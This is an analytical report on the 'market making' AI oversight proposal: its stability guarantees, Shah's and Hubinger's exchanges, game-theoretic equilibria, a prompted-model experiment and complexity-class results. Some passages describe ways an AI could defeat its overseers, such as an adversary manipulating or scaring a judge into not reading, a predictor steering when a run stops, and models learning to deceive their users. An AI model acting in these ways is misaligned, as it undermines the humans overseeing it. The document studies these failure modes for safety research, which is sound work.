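The last forecast lies between 0 and 1 and averages p₀, so its average squared distance from p₀ is at most p₀(1 − p₀), which never exceeds 0.25. This distance equals the average sum of the squared moves between forecasts. Each move of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so a run contains at most 25 such moves on average, however many rounds it lasts. Accurate forecasts therefore settle down eventually for any judge. Their stability is evidence of a robust verdict only if the adversary has really been looking for an argument that would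 overturn it.

Developers could check this using arguments that the adversary did not choose. They could have several separately trained models write arguments for the same transcript, then record the predictor's forecast after each one. In the game with two stories, a single draft about an infection would reveal the problem, provided that the predictor is accurate about that draft.

### Persuasion outside the game

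Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only one further argument. Suppose d is 0.05 and a surgeon has twelve remarks in favour of the operation, each of which would move the patient by 0.05. Together they could move the patient from 0.35 to 0.95, though none exceeds the bound.

Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose the town has two physiotherapists, and one retires next month while the other treats only children. Learning either fact alone doesn't change the patient's verdict, because he would still have someone to supervise his exercises. Learning both might move it from 0.35 to 0.9, because he would have nobody. If one round remains and the adversary may mention only one fact, it cannot move the forecast.

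Hubinger expects a myopic adversary to put everything that pushes in its chosen direction into one message. That would deal with both examples, since the twelve remarks or the two facts would arrive together and the forecast would jump. But this requires messages long enough to hold the whole case and a judge who can understand them. Limiting their length makes the judge's task easier but weakens the guarantee.

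The set X also contains only what the adversary can produce. It excludes a trial published after training, and it excludes photographs if the adversary can only write text. A more capable model released next year may produce arguments that this adversary could not.

A later persuader may also have different incentives. In the game, the adversary is rewarded as much for lowering the forecast as for raising it, so it has a reason to answer a misleading argument in either direction. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has no such reason to correct herself. Suppose the recovery story takes the patient's opinion to 0.60, and a reply about exercises brings it back to 0.35. The predictor foresees the whole exchange, so its forecast stays at 0.35 throughout. After training, the patient asks the predictor and sees only that number. If the surgeon tells him the recovery story just before he decides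 whether to sign the consent form, he may sign, because he has never read the reply.

The forecast was right about what the patient would think after reading both sides, but he never read the exchange. Any robustness therefore applies only to the view he would hold if he had read the full transcript.

### A judge who has stopped reading

The guarantee can hold exactly and still be worthless, for example if the first message pushes the judge to an extreme answer and stops him from reading further. For the patient with the bad knee, that message might be a warning that he has a blood clot and that every minute he spends reading makes it more dangerous.

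The predictor is then accurate on all the longer transcripts, and d is zero however thoroughly the adversary searches. Ofer, who raised the case in a comment, pointed out that the adversary would also get the largest possible reward for that step, so training could favour such a message if one exists. He later added that the same problem seems to apply to debate.

Another commenter imagined the predictor itself printing an instruction for the judge to run out of the room. The judge leaves and never reads what the adversary writes, so the output is stable. Someone replied that the predictor prints its answer only after it has converged with the adversary, and that the adversary prints nothing directly to the judge. The commenter answered that the predictor would only need to settle on a forecast in which its own simulated judge walks out, so no real person has to leave.

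Hubinger requires the predictor to forecast what the judge would think if he never saw the forecast. This helps against the spoken instruction to run, but not against Ofer's message, which comes from the adversary and is part of the transcript the judge is supposed to read.

The developers could detect some of these cases by adding a decisive argument to the end of a settled transcript. For example, they could add a letter from the hospital stating that it has cancelled all knee operations for a year. A patient who had read the letter would change his verdict about having the operation now, so if he did not change it, the developers would know that his verdict had been stable for the wrong reason.

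### When to stop

The bound concerns the verdict at the end of the game, so its meaning depends on when the game ends. If a patient always agrees with the last speaker and every run has six rounds, nothing the adversary says in the third round affects his final verdict, because only the sixth argument counts. The forecast is therefore completely stable at the third round, even though each new argument reverses his opinion. This is true even with an accurate predictor and an adversary that has searched exhaustively. With a fixed number of rounds, developers need to check stability in the last round, when no later argument can undo the effect of the adversary's argument.

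The commenter who asked Hubinger about stopping rules worried that, on a question that takes a long time to settle, the judge's opinion at the cut-off may be almost random because it depends on the judge's background beliefs and psychology. The commenter thought this would matter less if people stayed uncertain until they had heard enough, but doubted that most people could.

Stopping at convergence avoids an arbitrary cut-off but has two problems. If the developers discard questions that take too long to converge, the predictor never trains on the most contested ones. The predictor also gains some control over when a run ends. By repeating the same forecast, it could end a run before the judge had heard much, when his opinion may be easiest to predict. This is a risk only with a far-sighted predictor, since a myopic one would have no reason to do it.

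Convergence could be very slow on the commenter's question about liberal democracy in 1690. The commenter wrote that after centuries of argument, people still don't fully understand whether voting is rational, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading widely where speech is free. Much of the relevant evidence also comes from elections held after 1690, which no adversary of the time could have cited. A run could have converged after considering every argument then available and still produced a verdict that later events would overturn.

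Suppose no question in training took more than 40 rounds to settle. A predictor that forecasts the judge's opinion at convergence would give the same answers throughout training as one that forecasts it after 100 rounds. The two could differ only on a question that took more than 100 rounds to settle, which might first come up after people had started to rely on the answers. The commenter raised this possibility, and Hubinger called it an inner alignment failure, meaning that the model has learned to pursue something other than what the training was meant to reward. He added that the distinction was murky.

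When the commenter pressed him on what would happen, Hubinger guessed that scaling up current methods would produce a model that tries to deceive its users. If the model were not deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the intended goal. Even a model that aimed to report the judge's settled opinion might not do so. Hubinger thought the simplest version would do something like averaging the judge's opinions over an exponentially distributed number of rounds, which gives steadily less weight to later opinions but has no fixed cut-off.

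Suppose a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a judge would hold an opinion of 0.2 for the first 30 rounds, then hear a decisive argument and stay at 0.9 for good. The chance of getting past round 30 is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so the forecast is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.235, and the judge's settled opinion barely affects it.

The commenter was thinking of urgent decisions, such as whether to join a system of government run by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that demands most of humanity's resources. Hubinger preferred to avoid decisions that permanently fix the future while people are still working things out, though he accepted that this might not be possible. He also hoped that honest AI systems would give better advice as they became more capable.

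### Settled and wrong

Hubinger was unsure that the answer would be good even if the predictor reported exactly what the judge would think at convergence, since he had conceded that some false arguments may survive every reply. He thought the result would probably be better than in debate, but he did not hold this view strongly. He saw the main attraction of market making as the possibility that it might achieve much the same as debate while using models that optimize only for the present step.

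A stable prediction guarantees a true verdict only under a further assumption about the judge, because the proof does not involve the verdict's truth. The assumption is that any false argument that persuades him has an available reply that changes his mind back, and that no correct argument has a misleading reply that permanently undoes its effect. Hubinger relies on the first half when he argues that an adversary will eventually have no incentive to use a misleading argument if another argument can undo its effect. A commenter objected that the reply must also fit into the transcript. A scare story might take one line while its refutation takes a course in statistics, so the judge could remain convinced by the story even though a complete reply exists.

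### An experiment with prompted models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho and colleagues tried to run the full cycle of forecasts and arguments on standard tests, using 16 existing language models without further training. One copy of a model, the market maker, reads a question with two possible answers and gives a claim, its reasons and a number from 0 to 1. A second copy, the trader, reads all this and writes one sentence to raise or lower the number as far as possible. Its prompt forbids making up information. The market maker then judges the question again, taking the trader's earlier sentences into account.

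A run ends after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three are within 0.2 of one another. The market maker gives its own answer to the question, so it serves as both predictor and judge, and there is no human judge or separate final verdict. The researchers compare its first and last answers with the answer key.

The experiments used five datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains ethical dilemmas from online advice forums. The other two are parts of a collection called ETHICS, one on basic moral intuitions and one on fairness. In one question from the moral intuitions part, the model has to decide whether it was wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid.

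The following table gives the average change in accuracy between the first and last answers, in percentage points, recalculated from the results for individual models.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
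| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

These averages match the published ones except for the GPT models on ETHICS Justice. The paper gives −1.00, but the five results average −0.31. Without GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, the average is exactly −1.00, so the published figure probably omits that model by mistake.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4.1 nano improved on every dataset, by between 2.5 and 7.9 points. Without it, the average gain for the GPT models falls to about 1.5 points on TruthfulQA and lies between −1.0 and +0.4 on the other four datasets. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA comes from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 3.5 points. The largest rise was 20.1 points.

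Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but still have considerable room to improve. The Qwen results on ETHICS Justice fit this. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 18 to 20 points, while the largest gained less than half a point. But the largest Qwen model had its family's best result on Scruples, and the largest Llama model had by far its family's best on TruthfulQA.

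These results concern accuracy. The comparison with the first answer does not show how much of any change came from the trader's arguments and how much from asking the model to think again. A control in which the market maker reconsidered the question without a trader would have helped.

The experiment provides even less evidence about stability. The stopping rule would accept the sequence 0.42, 0.51, 0.60 as an equilibrium, although the answer has changed from no to yes and the number is still rising. A run can also stop after only two sentences from the trader. Gho and colleagues do not report how many runs met the rule and how many reached the limit of ten judgments.

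Neither condition of the guarantee has much support here. Nobody trained the market maker to forecast a later verdict, so there is no reason to expect its predictions to be free of drift. The trader writes one sentence without searching through alternatives, and because it is a copy of the market maker, it is likely to miss the same things. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not examine how the method performs with deceptive agents. A stable prediction in this experiment therefore means that a few honest sentences from a copy of the model did not change its prediction much.

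Researchers could test stability by continuing two copies of each settled transcript, with several messages in each. A different, stronger model would argue for yes in one copy and for no in the other. They could then measure how far the market maker's prediction moved and compare that with its movement in the last rounds of the original run.

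## How randomised arguments break the equilibrium

The one-step guarantee is useful only if training produces a stable forecast, which may never happen. In the game with two stories, the adversary can earn 0.8 by switching away from whichever story the predictor has learned to expect.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion under *AI safety via market making*. He made two objections that are easy to confuse, one about how persuadable the judge is and the other about how the adversary earns its reward.

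### A judge who can always be moved

Shah pointed out that the game has no pure equilibrium if, whatever answer the predictor gives, the adversary can say something that would make the judge give a different one. He thought the adversary could probably do this even when the predictor's answer is true.

His example is a judge who wants the sum of 100 numbers, which is really about 1,000. The adversary claims it picked two of the numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest. The adversary benefits even if the judge only partly believes the claim, as long as it moves his answer slightly away from the right one.

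Hubinger again relied on a later argument to undo the misleading one, and Shah objected that the transcript must have room for the later argument. Hubinger also thought cross-examination might expose the lie about the sampling.

### An adversary that earns nothing

Market making is supposed to reach an equilibrium in which the predictor gives the true answer at once and never changes it, so the adversary earns nothing. Shah's other objection is that even a myopic adversary would do better to randomise. If it randomly reveals a piece of evidence in some runs and stays silent in others, a predictor trained against it can't know in advance what the judge will read, so its forecast moves when it finds out. The adversary then earns a reward on average at every step.

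Hubinger disagreed about what counts as myopic. He wants an adversary that treats the predictor as fixed and picks the argument with the largest reward for the current step. Such an adversary gains nothing by randomising. Randomising helps only because a predictor trained against a randomising adversary makes different forecasts, so to have a reason to randomise, the adversary would have to consider how its own policy affected the predictor's past training.

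Hubinger compared this to a dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and takes as given whatever the action cannot influence. Evidential and updateless decision theory can also take into account that someone else has predicted the choice. Hubinger wants an adversary that follows causal decision theory, because he thinks one that follows either of the others could be deceptive even if it cared about only one step.

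Shah asked how anyone would train it. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy-gradient method, which makes the adversary more likely to repeat an argument that earned more reward than usual. He said this would neither push the adversary away from myopia nor guarantee it, and he proposed adding the checks on myopia from his original post.

Shah answered that he expected the training to fail. He guessed that even with unlimited data, exploration and model capacity, it would not end with the predictor reporting the truth. By contrast, he thought one could prove that debate converges to its equilibrium when a model trains against itself, because debate is zero-sum. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which tested debate with language models as judges, notes that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training.

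### One argument left

Neither Shah nor Hubinger calculated where market making would settle. This report derives the results below from the losses that Hubinger published.

Suppose the adversary has one argument left. Its best argument for "no" would lead the judge to a final verdict of a, and its best argument for "yes" would lead him to b. The predictor gives a forecast p, the adversary reads it and chooses an argument, and the judge gives a verdict v. The adversary's reward is |v − p|. The predictor's penalty is the log loss, which is lowest on average when p equals the average verdict. The predictor treats the adversary's strategy as fixed, as it does when it learns from past verdicts.

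There are three cases:

- If p is below the midpoint, (a + b)/2, then b is further away than a, so the adversary always argues for b. The predictor's best forecast is then b, which is above the midpoint.
- If p is above the midpoint, the adversary always argues for a, and the best forecast is then a, which is below the midpoint.
- If p is exactly at the midpoint, arguing for a or for b earns (b − a)/2, and anything in between earns less. The midpoint is the right forecast only if the adversary argues for each extreme half the time.

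In the only equilibrium, therefore, the predictor forecasts (a + b)/2 and the adversary in effect tosses a fair coin. The predictor never gains by randomising its forecast, because the average log loss has a single lowest point.

If the adversary can move the patient with the bad knee to any verdict from 0.6 to 0.9, the predictor forecasts 0.75 and the adversary gains 0.15 in every run. Arguing for 0.6 and arguing for 0.9 gain it the same amount, so it has no reason of its own to choose them equally often. The predictor's response keeps the choice even. If the adversary argues for 0.9 more often, the forecast rises above 0.75, and the adversary then gains more by arguing for 0.6.

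The patient finishes at 0.6 in half the runs and at 0.9 in the other half. The forecast of 0.75 is accurate because it is the average verdict, but he never holds that opinion.

Market making produces a stable prediction in the last round only if a equals b, meaning that the judge's verdict was already robust to every argument the adversary could still make. Shah's objection about persuadable judges is correct here, and any gap between a and b is enough to make the prediction unstable.

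A small gap does little damage, however. If the false claim about sampling moves the judge's sum from 1,000 to only 1,010, the price is 1,005. Developers who keep the adversary can also estimate the gap by doubling the distance that the last argument moves the forecast. If the forecast moves by 0.15, the verdicts differ by up to 0.3.

### Working backwards from the last round

Longer games are harder to define. Shah objected that the adversary's training problem isn't well-posed, because the adversary is supposed to ignore later steps even though its arguments affect what it will face in them. One solution is to treat the adversary at each step as a separate player who cares only about that step's reward. The game can then be solved backwards from the last step.

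In the last round, the price at each transcript is the midpoint of the possible verdicts. The adversary in the round before chooses between transcripts that already have prices, so it faces the same problem as before, with prices in place of verdicts. If the predictor is accurate on every transcript, the rule for each round is

price(Q) = ½ × [highest price(Q + x) + lowest price(Q + x)]

where x runs over the arguments the adversary could add. Whenever the highest and lowest differ, the adversary chooses between them with equal probability.

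Suppose there are two rounds, and the adversary opens with argument A half the time and argument B half the time. After A, a second argument takes the judge to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the price is 0.5. After B, the judge finishes at 0.9 whatever comes next, so the price is 0.9. The opening price is the average of the two, 0.7. The judge finishes at 0.9 in half the runs, at 0.2 in a quarter and at 0.8 in a quarter, so the average verdict is also 0.7.

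The opening price differs from 0.55, the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible verdicts, because the verdict of 0.2 counts for less: the adversary has to make two particular choices to reach it. The price would be 0.55 if the adversary were far-sighted and maximised its total reward over both rounds. It would then open with A seven times out of eight, because A leaves it with something to earn in the second round. Myopia therefore changes the price in this example, but the adversary randomises whether or not it is myopic.

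Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues had already studied this rule in *Richman Games*, which analyses a family of games that David Richman suggested in the late 1980s. Two players, Blue and Red, move a token along arrows between points, and each tries to bring it to a different final point. They bid money for the right to make each move, and the winner of the bid pays the loser. Each position has a critical share of the money, above which Blue can force a win. This critical share is the average of the highest and lowest critical shares among the positions that can come next. If the players toss a fair coin for each move instead of bidding, the critical share equals the probability that Red wins when both play as well as possible.

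A run of market making has the same price as a game in which a coin toss before each argument decides whether a speaker for "yes" or a speaker for "no" talks. Market making has only one adversary, which tosses the coin itself. Because the transcript only gets longer, the game never returns to an earlier position, so the prices can be calculated directly by working backward from the end.

*Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, by Peres, Schramm and colleagues, gives an example of a strategy that relies on players alternating turns. Two captains pick baseball teams from a group with only two pitchers, and a team without a pitcher always loses. If the captains alternate, each can wait until the other picks a pitcher and then pick the remaining one. If a coin toss decides who picks next, there is an even chance that both pitchers end up on the same team. Similarly, a speaker who is sure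 of the next turn can save a reply to a misleading argument until it is needed, but in market making that turn may never come.

### Shah's coins

Shah illustrated his objections with a row of flipped coins. The judge has to say how many landed heads, but he can look at only one coin at a time, while the predictor and the adversary see them all. His answer is the number of heads he has seen plus half the number of coins he hasn't seen. Dividing that answer by the total number of coins gives the probability that a randomly chosen coin shows heads, so the published losses apply. The figures here are numbers of heads because those are easier to follow.

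Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads, and the adversary can reveal ten. The judge initially estimates that 500 show heads. Each head he sees raises his estimate by a half and each tail lowers it by a half, so whichever ten coins the adversary honestly reveals, his final estimate must be between 495 and 505, far from 600.

Shah considered an adversary that reveals coins at random. On average it reveals six heads and four tails, so the predictor should forecast 501. The first coin then moves the forecast up by about 0.4 if it is a head and down by about 0.6 if it is a tail. This adversary gains more than it would in the truthful state, which is all Shah needed to show. But random revelation is not an equilibrium, because the adversary gains more from showing tails than heads. It therefore shows tails more often, and the forecast falls until it gains the same from either, at 500.

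In equilibrium, the forecast contains no information about the coins. The predictor can see that 600 coins show heads, but it forecasts 500. It would also forecast 500 if there were 60 heads or 900, as long as the adversary had at least ten heads and ten tails to reveal.

This judge has no chance to learn the truth, possibly because the transcript is too short to reveal every coin. Shah was less sure what would happen with a transcript long enough to reveal them all, but he suspected that the adversary would learn to say nothing sometimes, so that the predictor could not settle on the right answer.

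An example with two coins is enough to check this. Suppose both show heads, and in each of two rounds the adversary may reveal a coin or stay silent. The judge's estimate of the number of heads starts at 1, rises to 1.5 once he has seen one head, and reaches 2 once he has seen both.

If the adversary says nothing in the first round, the judge will finish at 1 or 1.5, so the price is 1.25. If the adversary reveals a coin in the first round, the judge will finish at 1.5 or 2, so the price is 1.75. The opening price is halfway between these, at 1.5. The truth is 2, and two true statements would prove it, but the adversary makes both in only a quarter of runs.

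### What the coins settle

In the two-coin game, the adversary is myopic in Hubinger's sense. Suppose the predictor starts in the truthful state and forecasts 2 because it expects the adversary to reveal both coins. The adversary reveals the first as expected. In the second round, it can reveal the other coin and earn nothing, or stay silent, which leaves the judge at 1.5 and earns it 0.5. It prefers silence even though it treats the predictor as fixed and considers only the current step, so it doesn't need to reason about how its policy affects the predictor's training.

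Shah was right that the truthful state is not an equilibrium in this game, and a stricter definition of myopia doesn't make it one. Hubinger was right about the argument Shah gave at that point, which compared the rewards of whole policies and let the predictor adapt to each one. But Shah's conclusion follows without that argument.

When one argument remains, the two kinds of adversary even behave alike. Suppose the adversary argues for b with probability q and counts the predictor's adaptation to q. The forecast will be a + q(b − a), and the average movement will be

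2q(1 − q)(b − a)

which is largest when q is one half. An adversary that chooses its policy in this way deliberately picks the fair coin. One that takes the predictor as given is pushed to the same coin by the predictor's reactions. If randomising could earn either of them anything, two of the available arguments must lead to different verdicts, and in that case the judge is already persuadable in the way Shah described.

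The remaining disagreement is about the judge. Hubinger expected that a misleading argument would usually have a reply that undoes it. If so, the range of verdicts might narrow enough by the end for the equilibrium price to be close to the right one.

### Replies, silence and longer games

Suppose the patient would hold a view of 0.2 after hearing a fair account of his knee. The story about quick recoveries raises his view to 0.8. Hearing about the trial comparing surgery with exercises brings it back to 0.2, and after that the story never sways him again. The adversary may mention the trial before or after the story, or say nothing.

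If the adversary has already told the story and one round remains, it has room to give the reply. But the patient will finish at 0.2 if the adversary gives the reply and at 0.8 if it doesn't, so the price is 0.5 and the adversary replies only half the time. A reply must therefore exist and fit in the transcript, and someone must also be more likely than not to make it.

More rounds do help in this case. With n rounds, the opening price is

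0.2 + 0.6/2ⁿ

which is 0.5 for one round, 0.35 for two and about 0.22 for five. Each extra round gives the adversary another even chance of mentioning the trial, and once it has done so the patient's view is fixed. This supports Hubinger's reply to Shah, provided that a refutation is permanent and the game is long enough.

This would not work if the adversary had an endless supply of stories as persuasive as the first, each needing its own reply. In every round, the adversary could then leave the patient at either 0.2 or 0.8. The price would stay at 0.5 however long the game lasted, because only the last argument counts.

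Longer games also help with the two coins, because a coin stays revealed once the judge has seen it. In each round the adversary reveals a coin with probability one half, until none are left. The opening price rises from 1.5 with two rounds to about 1.69 with three, 1.89 with five and 1.99 with ten. With the 1,000 coins, however, it takes at least 200 revelations to move the judge's count from 500 to 600, and his count can still change until he has seen nearly all the coins. Most questions people would want to ask such a system are more like the 1,000-coin case.

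Another possible repair is a judge who becomes suspicious when the adversary says nothing, but this often works only because the adversary's motive is known. If a seller won't say how old a car's tyres are, a sensible buyer assumes they are old. The adversary in market making earns as much by lowering the forecast as by raising it, so the judge can't tell from its silence which way to adjust. In the two-coin game, a judge who counts every unseen coin as tails will finish at 0, 1 or 2, and the opening price falls from 1.5 to 1. A judge who counts unseen coins as heads gives the right answer when both coins are heads, but has the same problem in reverse when both are tails.

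A judge who understood the game perfectly wouldn't do much better. If the adversary treats heads and tails alike, it is as likely to stay silent about two tails as about two heads, so the judge's best answer after two silent rounds is still 1.

Forbidding silence would solve the two-coin game, because the adversary would have to reveal both coins and the price would be 2. In a real argument, however, the adversary could make an irrelevant remark instead. The judge would then need to recognise that the adversary had left out something important, which he often can't do, and this is the reason for using the game.

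Shah accepted that the judge could also make the coin game work with some strategy, but he thought it unreasonable to expect the judge to find one for every question. Hubinger mainly suggested letting arguments cite the predictor's answers to other questions, which changes the game enough to need a separate analysis.

### Changing the adversary's reward

If debate converges because it is zero-sum, perhaps market making should be zero-sum as well. The simplest way to do this is to set the adversary's reward equal to the predictor's log loss. When the forecast p is above one half, this reward rises as the verdict v falls, so the adversary argues for the lowest verdict it can produce. When p is below one half, it argues for the highest.

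For a patient whose verdict can range from 0.6 to 0.9, this gives a pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. The predictor's forecast settles at 0.6, and the adversary always argues for 0.6, which earns it 0.673. Switching to the argument for 0.9 would earn it only 0.551.

The price has stopped moving because the adversary's reward no longer depends on moving the forecast. The argument for 0.9 still exists and would still move the patient by 0.3, but the adversary doesn't use it. The one-step guarantee requires an adversary that looks for the argument that moves the forecast furthest, so the guarantee no longer applies. A stable price is therefore no longer evidence that the forecast is robust to further argument.

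The price is also less informative. The adversary now does best by leaving the judge as unsure as possible, so the price is whichever attainable verdict is closest to 0.5. If the verdict can range from 0.2 to 0.4, the price is 0.4. If the range includes 0.5, the price is 0.5. So if one argument would leave the judge undecided about a patient and another would leave the judge nearly certain, that patient gets the same forecast as one about whom nothing is known.

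The equilibrium depends on the reward. Hubinger's Kullback–Leibler reward for open questions can be applied to a judge who answers "yes" with probability v. In his market analogy, the trader's return depends on the share price. The table below compares the equilibrium under each reward when the adversary has one argument left.

| Adversary's reward | Price for verdicts from 0.6 to 0.9 | Runs in which it argues for 0.9 | Price for verdicts from 0.45 to 0.95 |
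|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.75 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.76 | 54% | 0.73 |
| Trader's return | 0.69 | 31% | 0.63 |
| Predictor's log loss | 0.60 | 0% | 0.50 |

The Kullback–Leibler row shows that the zero-sum property alone doesn't stop the adversary from randomising. The predictor's average log loss is the divergence plus an amount that depends only on how unsure the judge is at the end. The predictor can't change that amount, so it can only reduce the divergence, which is exactly what the adversary is trying to increase. The one-round game is therefore already zero-sum in every respect that affects the predictor's and adversary's choices.

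No choice of reward can make a persuadable judge robust. If two arguments lead the judge to different verdicts, the reward only determines which single number the predictor should use to represent those verdicts.

### Going round in circles

Whether training takes the models to an equilibrium depends on how they learn.

Suppose the developers train the adversary and the predictor in turn, holding one fixed until the other has found its best response. If the judge's verdict can range from 0.6 to 0.9, the predictor might start at 0.7. The adversary learns to argue for 0.9, and the predictor learns to forecast 0.9. The adversary then learns to argue for 0.6, the predictor learns to forecast 0.6, and the adversary goes back to arguing for 0.9. This cycle continues as long as training does. The deployed predictor will therefore give users 0.6 or 0.9, depending on when the developers stopped training.

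Players can also cycle in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, if Anna and Ben take turns switching to their best response, they keep switching between heads and tails forever, though the share of the time each plays heads approaches one half. Anyone proving that debate converges under self-play therefore has to specify the kind of self-play, and whether the final debaters converge or only the average of all the debaters along the way.

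Averaging works for market making in this example. Suppose the predictor learns from all past runs, weighted equally, instead of from the latest ones. After a first run that ends at 0.9, it forecasts 0.9. The adversary argues for 0.6, and the average drops to 0.75. If the adversary then happens to argue for 0.9, the forecast moves to 0.80, then 0.75, 0.78 and 0.75. Each new run changes the average less than the one before, so the forecast settles at the midpoint, 0.75.

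Training both models in small steps can have a similar effect. Let q again be the probability that the adversary argues for b. A policy-gradient method raises q in proportion to a + b − 2p, the extra reward from arguing for b instead of a. The predictor moves p in proportion to a + q(b − a) − p, the gap between the average verdict and its forecast. Each model keeps adjusting to the other, so p and q oscillate, but the −p in the predictor's rule damps the oscillations. Matching pennies has no such damping. Close to the equilibrium, with small enough steps, the models spiral in towards the midpoint. This calculation covers an adversary with two arguments and a predictor with a single number to learn, and large language models with many possible arguments might behave differently.

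Averaging and small steps settle the predictor's opening forecast at 0.75, but neither makes the judge's verdict robust. In each run, the adversary still moves the forecast to 0.6 or 0.9.

A short-sighted adversary can also learn to randomise without planning to. Training rewards arguments for "no" while the forecast is too high and arguments for "yes" while it is too low. A policy-gradient method uses only the reward that each argument received against the current predictor. Hubinger's preferred training method can therefore produce the behaviour that he classed as non-myopic.

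Shah wrote that he might one day simulate the coin game with some simple code, but no such simulation appears to have been published. Holmes's notebook and the experiment in *From Competition to Coordination* involved no training, so the predictor and the adversary could not adapt to each other in either. The two-coin game would be small enough to run on a laptop, with a table of numbers in place of each language model. If the derivation is right, a predictor trained with averaging or small steps should make an opening forecast of about 1.5, and the adversary should stay silent in about half the rounds in which it still has a coin to reveal. An opening forecast close to 2 would be evidence against the derivation and for Hubinger's view.

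## Arguments that quote the predictor

Shah also doubted that market making could handle questions as hard as debate can. A debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better, but in market making he has to reach the right conclusion himself, so he can confirm an answer only if its whole proof is short enough to read.

Shah's example is adding up a list when each argument may refer to only two numbers. In a debate over a list of 1,024 numbers, one side gives the total and the totals of the two halves, the other side picks the half it disputes, and the first side splits that half in the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge can look at it. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so he needs all 1,023 additions. For N numbers, debate takes about log N steps and market making about N.

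Hubinger's answer, in the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, was to let the adversary quote the predictor's answers to other questions.

### Adding four numbers

Suppose the list is 7, 5, 9, 4. The judge can add two numbers at a time, and he ignores every argument except these:

- For a list of one number, the adversary may point out that the sum is that number.
- For a longer list, the adversary may quote the predictor's most probable answer for each half of the list and add the two answers.

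Hubinger proves by induction that the predictor must then give the right total at once. He shows that it must be right about the shortest lists, and that if it is right about shorter lists, it must also be right about longer ones.

If the list contains only 7 and the predictor forecasts anything else, the adversary points to the 7, the judge answers 7, and the adversary earns a reward. The only forecast the adversary can't exploit is 7. The same reasoning applies to the lists containing only 5, only 9 and only 4.

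Next take the list 7, 5. The judge accepts only an argument that quotes the answers 7 and 5 and adds them. If the predictor forecast 14, the adversary could earn a reward by showing that the sum is 12, so the predictor has to forecast 12. For 9, 4 it has to forecast 13. For the whole list, the adversary can quote 12 and 13, so the predictor has to forecast 25. The judge does one addition to check this argument, and he would still do only one if the list had a million numbers.

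The rule also leaves the adversary with only one number to argue for, so it can't randomise between a high answer and a low one. But it can still say nothing, and Hubinger doesn't specify what the judge should answer then. If the judge answers "don't know", the adversary again has two verdicts to choose from, and a confident forecast of 25 is not an equilibrium. If the judge were allowed to question the predictor himself, he could look up the two halves and add them without help. The adversary would then have nothing to do, and the predictor would copy a judge who consults it, as in imitative amplification.

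Shah accepted that market making could in the limit solve any problem a computer can solve, provided the judge trusts the quoted answers and the training works, but he doubted that the training would work.

### What it means to reach a complexity class

Hubinger made the general claim precise in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post from July 2020. A complexity class is a set of problems that computers can solve within some limit on time or memory, where the limit depends on the length of the question. The classes that matter here contain yes-or-no problems:

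- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.
- PSPACE sets the same kind of limit on memory instead of time.
- EXP allows the number of steps to grow exponentially. If each extra symbol doubles the work, a question of 10 symbols takes about 1,000 steps and one of 100 symbols takes about 10³⁰.
- NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.
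- R contains every problem that some program always answers correctly in the end, however long it takes.

Hubinger assumes that the judge can solve only the problems in P, and that questioning the models uses none of his computation. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has some strategy under which any model that minimises its loss always answers correctly. If the judge knows that the model is optimal, he can rely on its answer without being able to check it.

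The proof for market making replaces the list of numbers with the run of a simple computer. The adversary establishes what the computer was doing at step 1,000,000 by quoting the predictor's answers about step 999,999, and the judge checks that one step follows from the other. The adversary answers the original question by naming the step at which the computer stopped and quoting its result. Even in a run of a trillion steps, the step numbers have at most 13 digits, so the judge can read every question, and market making reaches EXP.

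If the models can also use pointers, which are short references to longer texts, the judge can inspect one symbol of a memory too large to read in full. The length of the run no longer matters, and market making reaches R.

In the original list, market making was the only scheme at EXP. A commenter then sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he had been preparing a similar proof, and he published a corrected list six days after the first.

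| Scheme | Original lower bound | Corrected lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Imitative amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R | R |

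In approval-based amplification, the person scores the model's answers with the model's help. In recursive reward modelling, a second model learns to imitate such scores and then trains the first. These two schemes and imitative amplification have no adversary, yet all three reach EXP with nearly the same strategy. The result therefore seems to come from the judge's use of the model's answers to smaller questions, and it gives little reason to prefer market making. These results are only lower bounds, so a scheme lower in the table is not necessarily stronger.

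Hubinger was reasonably confident in his proofs, but he noted that he is not a complexity theorist, and he left out one long step of the EXP proof because he considered it tedious.

### Errors the judge passes on

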